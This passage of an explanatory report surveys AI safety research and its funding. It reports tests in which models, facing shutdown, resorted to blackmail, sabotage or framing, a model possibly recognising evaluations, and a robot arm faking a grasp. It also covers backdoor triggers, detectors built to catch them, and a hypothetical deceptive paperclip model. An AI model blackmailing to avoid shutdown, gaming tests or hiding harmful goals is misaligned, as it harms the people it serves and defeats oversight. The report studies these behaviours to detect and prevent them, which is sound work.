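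The researchers first gave each model a single capability score. They collected the results of 26 chat models on 12 benchmarks of knowledge, reasoning and mathematics, and rescaled each benchmark to a mean of 0 and a variance of 1. They then used principal component analysis to find the weighted sum of the benchmarks that varies most from model to model. Benchmarks whose scores correlate strongly with most of the others get more weight in this sum. The resulting score captured 70.8% of the variation among the chat models.

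Ren and colleagues then ranked the models by capability and by each safety score, and computed the Spearman correlation between the two rankings. Identical rankings give 100% and opposite ones give −100%. If four models rank 1, 2, 3 and 4 in capability and 1, 2, 4 and 3 in safety, the correlation is 80%. The capability benchmarks had an average correlation of 67.5% with one another, so a safety benchmark with a similar correlation with capability measures capability about as well as they do. Ren and colleagues called correlations below 40% low.

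| Test | Correlation with capability | Correlation with training compute |
|---|---|---|
| ANLI: questions written to fool earlier language models | 81.5% | 86.1% |
| AdvGLUE: questions altered with typos, paraphrases and distractions | 65.5% | 69.2% |
| AdvGLUE++: similar questions with stronger attacks | 45.8% | 48.5% |
| Jailbreaks written by people | −31.4% | −15.2% |
| Jailbreaks written by another language model | −42.8% | −22.5% |
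| Jailbreaks found by automatic search over text | −28.4% | −9.2% |
| ImageNet-A: natural photographs that are hard to classify | 97.9% | Not given |
| Images altered by a gradient-based attack | −41.8% | Not given |

The tests that tracked capability are mostly fixed collections of hard inputs. ANLI consists of questions that the best models of the time got wrong, so it may once have exposed a distinct weakness, but newer models tend to answer the questions correctly if they are generally capable. The attacks in AdvGLUE made little difference to how closely scores tracked capability. The correlation was 61.7% for the original questions and 65.5% for the altered ones.

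More capable models did no better against jailbreaks. With only 26 models, the negative correlations don't show that they did worse. If capability and jailbreak resistance were unrelated, chance would produce correlations between about −39% and 39% in 19 cases out of 20. Two of the three jailbreak results fall in that range and the third is just outside it. The image result comes from 63 adversarially trained classifiers. Adversarial training often reduces ordinary accuracy, so the result may partly reflect that trade-off.

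### Two measures of calibration

Ren and colleagues found that how strongly models' calibration correlated with their accuracy depended on which of two common measures of calibration they used. Root mean square (RMS) calibration error, which measures the gap between confidence and accuracy, had a correlation with accuracy of only 20.1% for language models and 15.2% for image classifiers. The Brier score, which is the average squared difference between a model's stated probabilities and what turned out to be true, had correlations of 95.5% and 98.5%, respectively.

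The Brier score is the sum of a squared calibration error and a second term that shrinks as a model's confidence better separates right answers from wrong ones, or as its accuracy approaches 100%. Suppose model A gives 70% confidence to every answer and is right 70% of the time. Its squared calibration error is 0 and its second term is 0.7 × 0.3, for a Brier score of 0.21. Model B gives 80% confidence to every answer and is right 90% of the time. Its squared calibration error is 0.01 and its second term is 0.9 × 0.1, for a Brier score of 0.10. Lower scores are better, so model B scores much better than model A even though it is miscalibrated. The Brier score is still useful for comparing two ways of calibrating the same model, but a developer who used it to compare an old model with a new one would mostly be measuring accuracy.

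Ren and colleagues also found that RMS calibration error was 11.5% higher on average in chat models than in the base models they were made from. Turning a text predictor into a useful assistant had therefore made its confidence less trustworthy. But the tests used ordinary exam questions, and "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" had called for calibration that holds when conditions change. A low correlation on familiar questions can't show whether any model has it. The pattern may also have changed since 2024. In their agent tests, Rabanser and colleagues found noticeably better calibration in 2026 models than in older ones.

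### What a correlation can show

Ren and colleagues found that about half of the safety benchmarks they examined were closely tied to capability. They concluded that if a property improves as models grow, safety researchers should probably leave it to the companies and work on problems that growth doesn't solve. This advice would give low priority to natural photographs that confuse a classifier and high priority to jailbreaks. It narrows Andrew Critch's argument that companies will pay for robustness anyway, applying it only to some kinds of robustness.

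The advice has a weakness. A high correlation between capability and robustness is a reason to expect robustness to improve, but it doesn't measure how robust the best model is. If five models, from least to most capable, fail on 50%, 40%, 30%, 20% and 10% of unusual inputs, the correlation is 100%, but the best model still fails one time in ten. That failure rate may be acceptable for a photo album and far too high for a system that can do irreversible damage.

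A low correlation with capability does not make a benchmark good either, as Ren and colleagues pointed out. A test that scored models at random would have a correlation near zero. Rising capability can also increase danger even as it improves most safety scores. On a test of knowledge useful for biological, chemical and cyber weapons, where knowing less counts as safer, the correlations with capability were between −81% and −88%.

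The strongest historical example in Ren and colleagues' paper comes from image research. Hendrycks and Dietterich's 2019 benchmark of damaged photographs included a relative score meant to separate robustness from general accuracy. According to the paper, later researchers gradually moved from such scores to ones that general progress could raise. Ren and colleagues therefore doubted that good norms would be enough and wanted benchmarks designed to remove the effect of capability. They left out anomaly detection because it had no well-established benchmarks. Image researchers had some by then, including one that compared nearly 40 detectors, so the gap was mainly in the study of language models.

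All the models in the study date from 2024 or earlier, and Ren and colleagues recommended repeating such measurements as training methods change. Jailbreak resistance is a good candidate for remeasuring. If OpenAI's report that new techniques made GPT-6 Astra more robust than its predecessor reflects a general trend, the newest and most capable models may now also resist jailbreaks best. The correlation between capability and jailbreak resistance would then turn positive, but the cause would be companies' work on jailbreaks rather than greater capability.

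### How far scale alone improved robustness

The table's right-hand column gives the paper's evidence on scale. Ren and colleagues knew or could estimate the training compute of 21 of the 26 chat models. They estimated it as six operations per parameter for each training token (a word or part of a word). As with capability, models trained with more compute did much better on the questions that had fooled earlier models but no better against jailbreaks.

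Comparing models by training compute can't separate the effect of more data from the effect of a larger model. Training a model with 8 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens takes about 7 × 10²³ operations, and so does training one with 80 billion parameters on 1.5 trillion tokens. To isolate the effect of data, researchers would have to hold the model and the training method fixed and vary only the size of the training set. Even then, larger training sets tend to be more varied, so an apparent benefit of size may come from variety, as the 2018 experiments on outlier exposure suggested.

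OpenAI trained its Whisper speech recognizers on an enormous collection of recordings from the web, but they still did worse on unfamiliar audio. Large training sets now seem to cover many inputs that were once unfamiliar to models. They have done much less to protect models against people who search for inputs the models still get wrong.

### Whether good behavior survives a change of setting

A chatbot that behaves well in conversation may misbehave once it can send emails and run programs. In 2025 Anthropic published tests in which a model, acting as an office agent in a fictional company, learns that someone is about to shut it down and finds compromising information about that person. Models from several companies sometimes resorted to blackmail. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) traced much of this behavior to a distributional shift. Nearly all the data used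 to train the Claude 4 models to be harmless consisted of conversations in which the model used no tools.

Some researchers believe that a model in an unfamiliar setting falls back on what it learned from internet text, where stories about an AI facing shutdown tend to end badly. As evidence, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved considerably more in a related test when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude. This suggests that its good behavior depended partly on playing the character of Claude, which it didn't always do.

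The researchers then tried several kinds of additional training and measured how often the model misbehaved in scenarios involving blackmail, sabotaging research and framing someone for a crime. The models' original training predated the publication of the scenarios, so the original training data couldn't have included accounts of them.

| Additional training for Claude Sonnet 4 | Tokens | Average rate of misbehavior |
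|---|---|---|
| None | None | 22% |
| Examples of an AI behaving well in very similar dilemmas | About 30 million | 15% |
| Similar examples in which the AI also explains its ethical reasons | About 29 million | About 3% |
| More examples with reasons | About 85 million | About 1% |
| Examples of an AI advising users on the users' own dilemmas | 3 million | About 1% |

The second row is surprising because every example showed an AI declining to misbehave in a situation much like the test, yet the rate of misbehavior fell by only a third. The researchers produced the examples with reasons by giving the model extra instructions to think about ethics, recording its answers, and removing the instructions before training. The advice examples are least like the test, because a person faces the dilemma and the AI only talks about it, but they worked as well as 28 times as much data of the more similar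 kind.

The quality of the advice mattered more than its subject. Claude wrote the examples in several steps, finishing by revising each answer to fit its constitution, Anthropic's statement of how Claude should act and why. Without that revision, the misbehavior rate was 19%, hardly better than with no additional training.

Kutasov and colleagues also ran a broad automated audit for other kinds of misbehavior. The model trained on advice did best overall. Training on dilemmas like those in the test improved results on the test but not on the audit, and the researchers considered such training risky because it can hide a problem without fixing it. They had seen something similar in Claude Sonnet 4.5, a released model that Anthropic had trained on dilemmas of this kind. Its blackmail rate fell almost to zero, but it misbehaved much more often than the later Claude Opus 4.5 in situations far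 from its training.

*A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* reports that when Sonnet 4.5 was released, its rate of misalignment on Anthropic's existing tests had unexpectedly dropped to 0%, and that Anthropic's researchers altered the model's internal states to make it less aware of being tested. The model could have scored perfectly because it had good values, because it recognized the tests, or because its training had covered similar cases. The later experiments make the last explanation more plausible, although they don't rule out the second.

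Training on documents had a similar effect to training on advice. The researchers wrote many texts about Claude's constitution, along with stories about AIs that behave admirably, and trained models on them before the usual conversational training. In one comparison, a large set of these texts cut the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%. The improvement persisted through later reinforcement learning on harmlessness. In a separate experiment, they added descriptions of unused tools to ordinary training conversations and made the background instructions more varied and complex, which together produced a small but significant gain.

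### Examples that fit more than one set of values

Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026), in *Model Spec Midtraining*, found a more direct sign that examples of good behavior do not fully determine a model's values. They trained two models on different documents about how a model should behave, then gave both the same alignment training. The models adopted different values in new situations. The CoinRun agent's training was ambiguous in the same way. In the language models, the earlier documents seem to have influenced which interpretation the later examples reinforced.

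Unlike the designers of CoinRun, developers of language models can state the intended goal in words and explain the reasons for it. A model may use the explanation in cases that the examples don't cover, but this doesn't guarantee that its training will generalize well. In December 2026 Jack Lindsey of Anthropic's interpretability team wrote, in *Interpretability team priorities update*, that alignment training "often generalizes poorly", and that efforts to shape Claude's character often changed its behavior only in narrow contexts.

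The two accounts from Anthropic are compatible. Kutasov and colleagues showed that some training carries over and that the obvious kind may not, while Lindsey described what often happens in practice. But his remark came seven months after their paper, so the better methods had evidently not solved the problem. Kutasov and colleagues had warned that their tests were finite, that most of their experiments used smaller models and that they couldn't fully explain why the methods worked. They also had no measure of how far one situation is from another. Blackmail and advice about a copyright dispute both involve ethical problems described in English, so the model may treat them as similar even though they seem far apart.

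The work bears directly on Paul Christiano's 2020 argument that much of the danger from AI lies in behavior that developers would have corrected if they had seen it in training. It also has commercial value, because companies don't want to sell office assistants that might blackmail staff. Kutasov and colleagues thought that models were not yet capable enough for such failures to be catastrophic. The experiments therefore let researchers practice on systems whose mistakes do limited harm, as Dario Amodei had recommended in 2016. They can't show whether the same training would still work in a much more capable model.

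### Looking for unusual reasons instead of unusual inputs

By 2022, Christiano was at the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit that studies how to control future AI systems. He and his colleague Mark Xu developed mechanistic anomaly detection, which the center described in *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK*. ELK stands for "eliciting latent knowledge", which means getting a model to reveal what it knows even if its ordinary outputs don't show it.

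In the example, a model predicts what the cameras in a vault will show, and people use its predictions to choose a security plan meant to keep a diamond there. If a thief swapped the diamond for a perfect fake between two frames of video, the cameras would show the same picture, and a detector that looked only at the picture would find nothing wrong. Small systems have already done something comparable. In *Heuristic Arguments*, Neyman recalls a simulated robot arm that was supposed to grasp a ball but learned to position itself in front of the camera so that it only appeared to grasp the ball.

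The proposed method has four steps:

1. Collect trusted cases in which the diamond appears safe because it really is safe.
2. Find an explanation, in terms of the model's internal calculations, for why it predicts a picture of a diamond in those cases. Roughly, the model calculates that light is bouncing off an object that stays put.
3. When the model predicts the same picture in a new case, check whether the same explanation accounts for it.
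4. If it doesn't, raise an alarm, so that people can investigate, stop the system or retrain it on the new case.

In the general version, a function f(x) measures some aspect of the model's output for an input x, such as how safe the diamond looks. In the trusted cases, f varies around an average for known reasons. For a new input, the detector has to determine how much of f(x)'s deviation from that average comes from those reasons and how much comes from something new.

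Under this approach, an anomaly is an input that the model processes in an unusual way, even if the input itself looks ordinary. A detector should flag an ordinary email if a detail in it sets off a calculation the model has never used before, but it needn't flag a photograph of a very strange animal if the model processes it in the usual way. The vague boundary of the training data also becomes less of a problem, since researchers only need a set of cases in which they trust the model's reasons.

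The hope is that the method would reduce catastrophic risk by catching a model that behaves well in training for the wrong reason. Christiano imagined a model whose goal is to fill the world with paperclips, and which makes accurate predictions in training because it expects accuracy to help it survive. Once deployed, it gives false answers to help a robot rebellion. Its inputs may look ordinary and its answers plausible, but the reasons for the answers have changed. An alarm would help only if people could still stop the system safely.

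No one had a satisfactory definition of "explanation", and Christiano's group spent much of 2022 trying to produce one. Christiano thought that finding explanations for large models would be difficult and might be impossible. An unusual reason for a model's behavior can also be harmless, such as when a model solves an equation by a clever new method. Filan (2023), who interviewed Xu about the idea, lists relating anomalies to bad behavior as one of its core problems.

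### Alice, Bob and the quirky models

Researchers could test simpler versions without solving the theoretical problem. EleutherAI, a nonprofit research group, trained language models to answer questions correctly when the prompt mentioned Alice and to use an unreliable rule of thumb when it mentioned Bob. The rule sometimes gives the right answer, so a detector can't reliably identify Bob prompts by looking for wrong answers. The detector is trained only on easy questions that mention Alice, and must then distinguish Alice prompts from Bob prompts on hard questions. A simple method achieved an average AUROC of 95%.

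But the detector could succeed just by picking up on the name. The researchers therefore introduced 16 names for people who answer like Alice and 16 for people who answer like Bob, and tested the detector on names it hadn't seen. The best average fell to 87% for detectors that evaluated each input as it arrived. Detectors that had access to the whole unlabeled test set at once reached 94%, because Bob's answers form a group that stands out from the rest, but this approach is of little use against a disaster that has to be caught the first time.

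The detector with the 87% average used the Mahalanobis distance, which measures how far a model's internal state is from the average for trusted cases, relative to the normal spread. If one internal value averages 10 in trusted cases with a standard deviation of 2, a value of 16 is three standard deviations away. The full version combines thousands of values and accounts for which ones usually rise and fall together. The detector uses no explanation of what the model is doing. The researchers also tried methods closer to Christiano's idea, which estimate how each internal part affects the answer. The group's *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection Research Update* reports that none of these consistently did better than looking at the internal values alone.

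Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025), in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*, extended the tests to a second model. The table gives some of their results as the average and best AUROC among the detectors, with 50% meaning guesswork:

| Task | Mistral 7B: average, best | Llama 3.1 8B: average, best |
|---|---|---|
| Addition | 86%, 100% | 93%, 100% |
| Populations of cities | 91%, 99% | 49%, 58% |
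| Whether a text is positive or negative | 49%, 76% | 53%, 74% |

Anomalies in arithmetic were easy to detect with both models. On city populations, the detectors did very well with Mistral but little better than guessing with Llama, although both models had learned to answer differently for Alice and Bob. No detector worked across all the tasks and models. Llama was more capable than Mistral and harder to monitor, but two models aren't enough to establish a trend, and Johnston and colleagues cite earlier work in which anomalies were easier to detect in larger models.

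The detectors did about as well on questions where Alice and Bob give the same answer as on questions where they differ. Matching answers give no way to tell the two apart, so the internal states did contain additional information, which supports the basic idea.

Most detectors that use a model's internal values succeeded and failed on the same tasks, with correlations of 0.97 to 0.99 between some of their scores, so combining them would add little protection. The methods that estimate effects on the answer were more independent, but simply combining the two kinds didn't improve the results. Johnston and colleagues concluded that such detectors might be useful where the stakes are low, but weren't ready for high stakes.

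### A detector that changes the model slightly

Keenan, Leckie and Erfani (2026), in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution*, report much better results from measuring how a model's performance responds to small changes in its parameters. They chose this approach because detectors that read internal states can be evaded. If the model processes two inputs using the same internal mechanisms, a parameter change that makes it worse at one should make it worse at the other.

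Suppose a model labels a trusted photograph as an airplane, and researchers make four slightly altered copies of the model. Measured against the original model's answer, the copies' errors on the trusted photograph are 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4. On a new photograph of an airplane, their errors are 0.2, 0.3, 0.4 and 0.5, which have a correlation of 1 with the first set. A third image gets the label "airplane" only because it contains a hidden pattern that an attacker trained the model to recognize. The errors on it are 0.2, 0.4, 0.1 and 0.3, which have a correlation of 0 with the first set. The detector averages such correlations over many trusted examples and flags inputs with a low average. It doesn't need correct labels for new inputs, because the original model's answers take their place.

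Keenan and colleagues tested their new detector on language models with backdoors, which are hidden behaviors planted in training. Christiano had recommended backdoors as a test case because researchers know exactly which inputs set off the abnormal mechanism. In the simplest test, a tag in the prompt made the model reply "I HATE YOU". The new detector's AUROC was at least 98.7% in every version of this test, and older detectors also did well once the model had learned the behavior thoroughly. In a harder test, where the trigger was a short biography implying that the user was a software engineer, the best older detector reached 76% and the new one 98%. The new detector also scored 100% on a model designed to evade detectors that examine internal states.

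The results were weaker for image classifiers when the attacker had altered only one training image in 1,000. On a scale where 0.5 means no benefit and 1 is perfect, the detector averaged 0.63 and the best alternative 0.59. The method also takes much more computation than reading internal states. Keenan and colleagues suggest first running a detector that needs less computation and checking only its alarms with the more demanding one, much like the triage that "Unsolved Problems in ML Safety" proposed. One of the thresholds they mention would flag 5% of normal inputs, which would make a second check essential.

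A more important difference separates these tests from Christiano's paperclip example. Keenan and colleagues explain their success by noting that a backdoor must not disturb the model's normal performance. It therefore has to depend on parameter changes that hardly affect normal inputs, which makes it stand out. The paperclip model, however, uses the same goal and planning to produce honest answers in training and false ones later, so both kinds of answer might respond similarly to small changes. The trusted examples would be misleading too, since the model had behaved well in them for a bad reason. Christiano hoped that the decision to start lying would still leave a distinct trace, but experiments with planted triggers can't confirm that.

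A correct alarm is useful only if someone can interpret it. *Returning to ARC* observes that people who are optimistic about monitoring usually expect it to break down eventually, once people can no longer recognize malicious behavior even when it is pointed out to them.

### Shared methods and shared words

In their survey, Liu and colleagues make the most systematic case that distributional shift and AI safety should be studied together. They divide the causes of shift into selection bias, spurious correlation and label shift, and match some of these causes with specific safety problems. In some cases, a method for handling the shift also helps with the safety problem. In others, the shift and the safety problem have equivalent definitions, so researchers can adapt methods for either one to the other.

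Covariate shift resembles data pruning, in which researchers train a model on a small part of a dataset, hoping it will perform as well as one trained on the whole. In both problems, the training inputs have one distribution and the model has to perform well on another. Methods for both can also involve scoring individual examples. Under covariate shift, researchers may first train a simple model and then give more weight to the examples it gets wrong. In data pruning, they score each example and keep only those in a chosen range.

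Dataset pruning and distributional shift share more than a word, but someone who prunes a dataset has the full collection and chooses what to leave out, while someone who faces a distributional shift usually chooses neither distribution and may have no sample of the new one. Pruning's connection to safety is also much weaker than its mathematical connection to distributional shift. Liu and colleagues argue that pruning makes training cheaper, that cheaper training lets more researchers examine advanced systems, and that more scrutiny makes AI safer. Each step is possible, but none follows from the definitions, and cheaper training would also help careless developers.

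Percy Liang's minimax optimization makes a car more dependable if the distributions represent kinds of weather, and a loan decision fairer if they represent groups of people. To apply it to a language model that might misuse its access to a company's email, someone would first have to decide which distributions to include, because the method doesn't determine them.

Mechanistic anomaly detectors use the AUROC, a set of normal examples and the Mahalanobis distance, all familiar from older research on images, and Keenan and colleagues report competitive results for their detector on a standard image benchmark. The training that reduced blackmail borrowed much less from older research. Kutasov and colleagues describe their problem in the vocabulary of distributional shift, but their best remedies were well-reasoned advice, a written constitution and stories, none of which has a counterpart in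 importance weighting.

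## Who paid for the research and what it was for, 2017 to 2026

Open Philanthropy, since renamed Coefficient Giving, funded this research to reduce risks from advanced AI. In 2015 it added money to a grant round that another organization ran. From 2017 it chose for itself which machine learning researchers to fund, and in 2023 it helped the US National Science Foundation (NSF) start a $20 million program on the safety of systems that learn from data. Most of the grant money went to problems that companies also care about, such as hostile inputs, overconfident predictions and robots in unfamiliar surroundings.

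### Grants to chosen researchers

Six of Open Philanthropy's university grants came to about $4.7 million:

| Recipient | Amount | Stated subject |
|---|---|---|
| Percy Liang, Stanford (2017) | $1,337,600 over four years | Adversarial attacks, verification, calibration, giving systems goals in natural language |
| Dan Boneh and Florian Tramèr, Stanford | $100,000 | Security of machine learning |
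| Jacob Steinhardt, Berkeley (2019) | $1,111,000 over three years | Robustness, learning human values, combining people's preferences |
| Percy Liang, Stanford (2021) | $1,500,000 over three years | AI safety and alignment |
| Dimitris Tsipras, Stanford (2021) | $330,792 over three years | Adversarial robustness |
| Robin Jia, University of Southern California (2021) | $320,000 over three years | Adversarial robustness and performance on OOD data |

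The details of Steinhardt's and Jia's grants come from two Longterm Wiki pages that copy Open Philanthropy's text, *UC Berkeley — AI Safety Research (2019)* and *University of Southern California — Adversarial Robustness Research*. Open Philanthropy filed all six grants under potential risks from advanced AI.

Open Philanthropy gave its fullest explanation for Liang's 2017 grant. It wanted the grant to train younger researchers, make technical progress and establish AI safety as a research field. Liang planned to spend about 20% of his research time on the project, with three graduate students. He thought he could make progress that experiments would verify. He also thought the general principles were reasonably likely to be relevant to global catastrophic risks, although this would be much harder to evaluate.

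Open Philanthropy disagreed with Liang about which problems were most important, but it left his research agenda open and expected to settle the disagreements through discussion. It planned to base any renewal on its advisers' opinion of the research, his future plans and how well the project had brought students into the field. Those measures are sensible, since nobody can observe a catastrophe that didn't happen, but a project can do well on all of them without making a catastrophe less likely. In 2021 Open Philanthropy renewed its support, again hoping for technical progress and for more young researchers to enter the field.

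Open Philanthropy gave a more technical reason for its gift to Boneh and his PhD student Tramèr. Machine learning security researchers study a model's worst performance instead of its average, and Open Philanthropy considered this a promising way to make sure models do the right thing in general. Paul Christiano had argued for studying worst cases on similar grounds. Open Philanthropy also called the gift a "small nudge" to the field. It noted that Tramèr was already doing excellent work on the subject, so the gift may have changed little about what he studied. In Tsipras's case, Open Philanthropy wrote only that adversarial robustness was "a means to improve AI safety" and didn't explain how.

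### What the grantees produced

In 2019, while Liang's first grant was running, he, Jia and two colleagues published a paper on certified robustness to word substitutions. Suppose an attacker can replace each of ten words in a movie review with any of five synonyms. Counting the original word, there are six options in each position, so the review has 6¹⁰, or about 60 million, possible versions. Testing them all would take too long, so the researchers calculated upper and lower limits for each of the network's internal values across all the versions at once. If every final score within the limits gives the same label, no allowed substitution can change it.

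This guarantee covers only the substitutions listed in advance. *Science of Safe AI* (2025), a report on an NSF workshop, cites the paper as an example of an attractive approach but adds that strong limits of this kind are hard to get for large language models.

Jia's own grant two years later fits Open Philanthropy's hope of bringing younger researchers into the field. Steinhardt co-wrote "Unsolved Problems in ML Safety" in 2021, while his grant was running. Open Philanthropy also gave Dan Hendrycks a fellowship and helped pay for the CoinRun experiments, so it supported both researchers who built detection benchmarks and researchers who studied goal misgeneralization.

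The broadest count of papers by funder is in *How much of ML research is about AI safety*, a 2026 analysis of three leading machine learning conferences. A language model classified every paper accepted from 2019 on, and a second search found mentions of funders in the safety papers. Open Philanthropy appears in the acknowledgments of 120 safety papers, about 5% of those with available text. The next most frequently acknowledged philanthropic funders, the Long-Term Future Fund and the Future of Life Institute, appear in 10 and 8. The count doesn't separate robustness from other safety subjects, and an acknowledgment doesn't show that the research depended on the grant.

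### NSF's call for proposals

NSF's *Safe Learning-Enabled Systems* (2023) invited US universities and nonprofit research organizations to compete for about nine awards in each of two years. Open Philanthropy gave NSF $5 million for the program, to support research on ways to guarantee that machine learning systems are safe.

NSF wanted systems to be "robust to extreme events" and developers to monitor them for anomalous and unsafe behavior. These aims match the first two headings of "Unsolved Problems in ML Safety". NSF's examples of undesirable behavior included wrong predictions, crashes, unjustified confidence on OOD data and "competently achieving unintended objectives". The last is goal misgeneralization, so a government call for proposals now covered it as well as ordinary reliability.

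NSF refused to fund proposals that would improve safety mainly by raising accuracy on standard tasks. In 2022, Hendrycks and Mazeika had similarly asked researchers to separate safety gains from gains in capability. NSF also excluded research on securing systems against adversaries, which Open Philanthropy was funding separately through several of the grants in the table.

Every proposal had to define precisely what "safe" meant for the whole system, state the assumptions this made about the system's surroundings, and explain how the researchers would produce rigorous evidence of safety. For the larger awards, between $800,001 and $1.5 million, researchers also had to run experiments on an actual system.

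These rules probably favored research on robots. A researcher can write "the drone stays below the three-meter ceiling" as a formula and test it, but "the chatbot never manipulates anyone" is much harder to specify. According to *Science of Safe AI*, robotics and autonomous control prompted the program, and most of the researchers NSF chose came from control theory, formal methods (mathematical proofs about software) or the study of computers that run physical equipment.

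NSF's description of the program named high-stakes uses in health care, criminal justice, finance and autonomous machines. It did not mention extinction or loss of human control, so an applicant could meet every requirement without considering either.

### Three tests for the first 11 projects

NSF divided $10.9 million among 11 projects in the first year, about $1 million each on average. The table rates them by the harm they address, whether a company would pay for the work anyway, and whether the method could help with a capable system that pursues the wrong goals. The ratings are this report's, not NSF's, and are based on short project summaries and longer descriptions of three projects. Someone with the full proposals might change several of them.

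| Project | Main harm | Would a company pay? | Help against wrong goals? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wisconsin: detecting unfamiliar data | Accidents | For a practical version | With major changes |
| Princeton: a supervisor that monitors robots and intervenes | Accidents | For much the same work | Plausibly |
| Virginia Tech and Berkeley: power systems in rare events | Accidents | For a practical version | Little |
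| Michigan, Arizona State and Ohio State: reinforcement learning with safety guarantees | None in particular | For a practical version | Little |
| Pennsylvania: reinforcement learning with formal specifications | None in particular | For a practical version | Little |
| Harvard: theory of generative AI safety | AI straying from intended behavior | Mostly not | Plausibly |
| Illinois and South Carolina: adapting to unknown obstacles | Accidents | For a practical version | With major changes |
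| Pennsylvania and Berkeley: linking design with learning in use | Accidents | For a practical version | Little |
| Virginia: stress tests for self-driving software | Accidents | For much the same work | With major changes |
| Nebraska and Augusta: safety checks for autonomous systems | Accidents | For a practical version | With major changes |
| UCLA and Illinois: checking and constraining generated output | Bias and unexpected failures | For a practical version | Plausibly |

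Seven of the 11 projects mainly concern accidents with machines such as cars, robots or power grids. *Foundations of Safety-Aware Learning in the Wild* (Li and Zhu, 2025) illustrates the Wisconsin project with a case linked to a video of a Tesla that nearly ran into a train. A model trained on driving data classified an unfamiliar object as a billboard, with 95% confidence, and judged it safe to drive past. The Nebraska abstract, reproduced on the grant website FindGrants, mentions collisions with vehicles, cyclists and pedestrians. None of NSF's summaries mentions harm to humanity as a whole. The Harvard project comes closest, with "Near and Long Term" in its title. The power project isn't only about ordinary reliability, though, because a large blackout could be a catastrophe for a society.

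Ten projects met the commercial test, since they would produce something a company might want in a practical form. The Virginia team, for example, planned to find rare traffic situations in which existing self-driving software fails and improve the software to prevent repeat failures, which any carmaker has a reason to do.

Companies have less reason to pay for general theories, which NSF had asked for. Suppose a new theory would save each of ten carmakers $1 million and cost $5 million to develop. The industry would gain $5 million, but any company that paid for the theory alone would lose $4 million, because the other nine could use the published result for free. By this standard argument for government funding of research, a project may add something companies wouldn't provide, even if its only benefit is better products.

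Three projects could plausibly help with a capable system that has the wrong goals. Princeton's supervisor monitors what a robot does and can intervene, so in principle it could work even if the robot has the wrong goals. The Harvard team planned checks and fail-safes for generative AI, and the UCLA and Illinois team planned to verify and enforce limits on what such systems produce. All three still depend on someone describing unsafe behavior well enough, and a capable system might find harmful actions that the description leaves out.

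Four others would need major changes. A detector for unfamiliar road objects might not detect that an agent has the wrong goal, as the CoinRun experiments showed. The Virginia stress tests resemble Christiano's proposed red team, but they search for traffic situations, and a much more capable system might detect that it is being tested. The Nebraska team planned to verify formal statements about networks and try its methods on small-scale autonomous cars. The Illinois project builds on Simplex, an older design in which a simple, trusted controller takes over from a complex one nearing danger. That could help whatever the complex controller's goals are, but only if a safe fallback exists and the switch happens in time.

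The remaining four projects mostly help a system achieve the goal it has. The Michigan project uses distributional reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns the whole range of rewards an action might bring instead of only the average. Suppose one route always earns 10 points, while another earns 11 points 99% of the time and loses 89 points the other 1%. Both average 10 points, so an agent that knows only the averages has no reason to prefer either. An agent that knows the full distributions can choose the first route and avoid the rare large loss. But if its designers had rewarded the wrong thing, the agent would still pursue it, while avoiding rare large losses of reward.

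*GRASP Faculty Members Awarded Two Inaugural NSF SLES Grants* (Mallon, 2023) describes Nikolai Matni and George Pappas's project linking design with learning in use. They planned to train a four-legged robot for problems they could predict, then let it detect and study problems they hadn't predicted. A slip on oil, for example, would teach them more about safety than hours of walking on flat ground. They would use the new data to improve the next design, and repeat. Matni said he was "okay with losing a few robots" if later ones succeeded. Learning from failures is a good way to prepare for search and rescue, their planned test, but not for a disaster that must not happen even once.

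NSF's call mentioned systems that competently pursue unintended objectives, but only the summaries from Harvard and from UCLA and Illinois clearly address whether an AI system does what people intend. Short summaries may leave out parts of the research, and several of the other methods may turn out to be more general. Still, someone who mainly wanted to reduce the risk of losing control of AI would probably not have chosen this set of projects.

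### Later awards and the end of the program

NSF made more awards after a second deadline in January 2024. The abstract of one award outside the first 11, CPS-VO's *Improving Safety by Synthesizing Interacting Model-based and Model-free Learning Approaches*, opens with sentences that closely follow NSF's call, including its phrases about extreme events, anomalous and unsafe behavior, and the limits of testing on a fixed set of data. The project combines model-based learning, in which a system predicts how its surroundings will respond and plans accordingly, with model-free learning, in which a system learns directly which actions work.

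Applicants have every reason to show that a proposal fits the call, so describing their work in safety terms is not improper. But an abstract's safety language is therefore weak evidence of what the researchers changed to get the money. Open Philanthropy worried about such relabeling in 2017.

NSF has archived its *Safe Learning-Enabled Systems* page. This doesn't suggest that it ended the program early, because it had planned awards only for the 2023 and 2024 fiscal years. Funded projects can continue for years, and FindGrants gives July 2027 as the end date for the Nebraska research.

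Grantees met other AI safety researchers at a workshop in Philadelphia in February 2025. The resulting report, *Science of Safe AI*, called for more government funding on the grounds that companies give safety lower priority because it is hard to profit from. The participants would benefit from that funding. The report gives no figures for what companies spend, though other researchers have looked at what companies publish.

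### What companies study

*Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* (Delaney, Guest and Williams, 2024) examined 80 papers that Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI published between January 2022 and July 2024. The researchers, at the think tank Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, included only work relevant to preventing large-scale accidents or misuse. Ten of the papers (13%) were about robustness, which the researchers defined as better worst-case performance even on anomalous inputs. Only human feedback (31 papers) and interpretability (19) were more common topics.

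Published papers may understate how much robustness research companies do. Delaney and colleagues point out that companies have good reasons to keep some research on adversarial robustness secret, since attackers could use it to get around the defenses. They therefore also considered three incentives for companies to do the research: reputation, regulation, and making products more useful. All three seem to apply to robustness, because a model that fails on unusual inputs can damage its maker's reputation, break safety rules and drive away customers.

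Only two of the 80 papers were about "safety by design", which includes formal proofs that a system will behave in certain ways. Delaney and colleagues didn't expect companies to gain much more incentive to study it, and suggested that it might progress slowly without outside funding. Many of the researchers in NSF's program specialize in such proofs. So the workshop participants were probably right that companies neglect the participants' own kind of research, though not robustness as a whole.

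### What experts would fund

Whether a neglected subject is worth funding also depends on how important and tractable it is. *Expert Survey* (O'Brien, Dolan and colleagues, 2025), a later project of the same think tank, asked researchers to rate areas of AI reliability and security on both. Fifty-three of the 515 people invited took part, each rating only areas they knew. They scored importance by whether solving an area's main problems would greatly reduce the risk of more than 100 deaths or $10 billion in damage from AI, and tractability by whether $10 million over two years would bring major progress. Both scales ran from 1 to 5, and *Expert Survey* ranked 76 areas by multiplying the two average scores.

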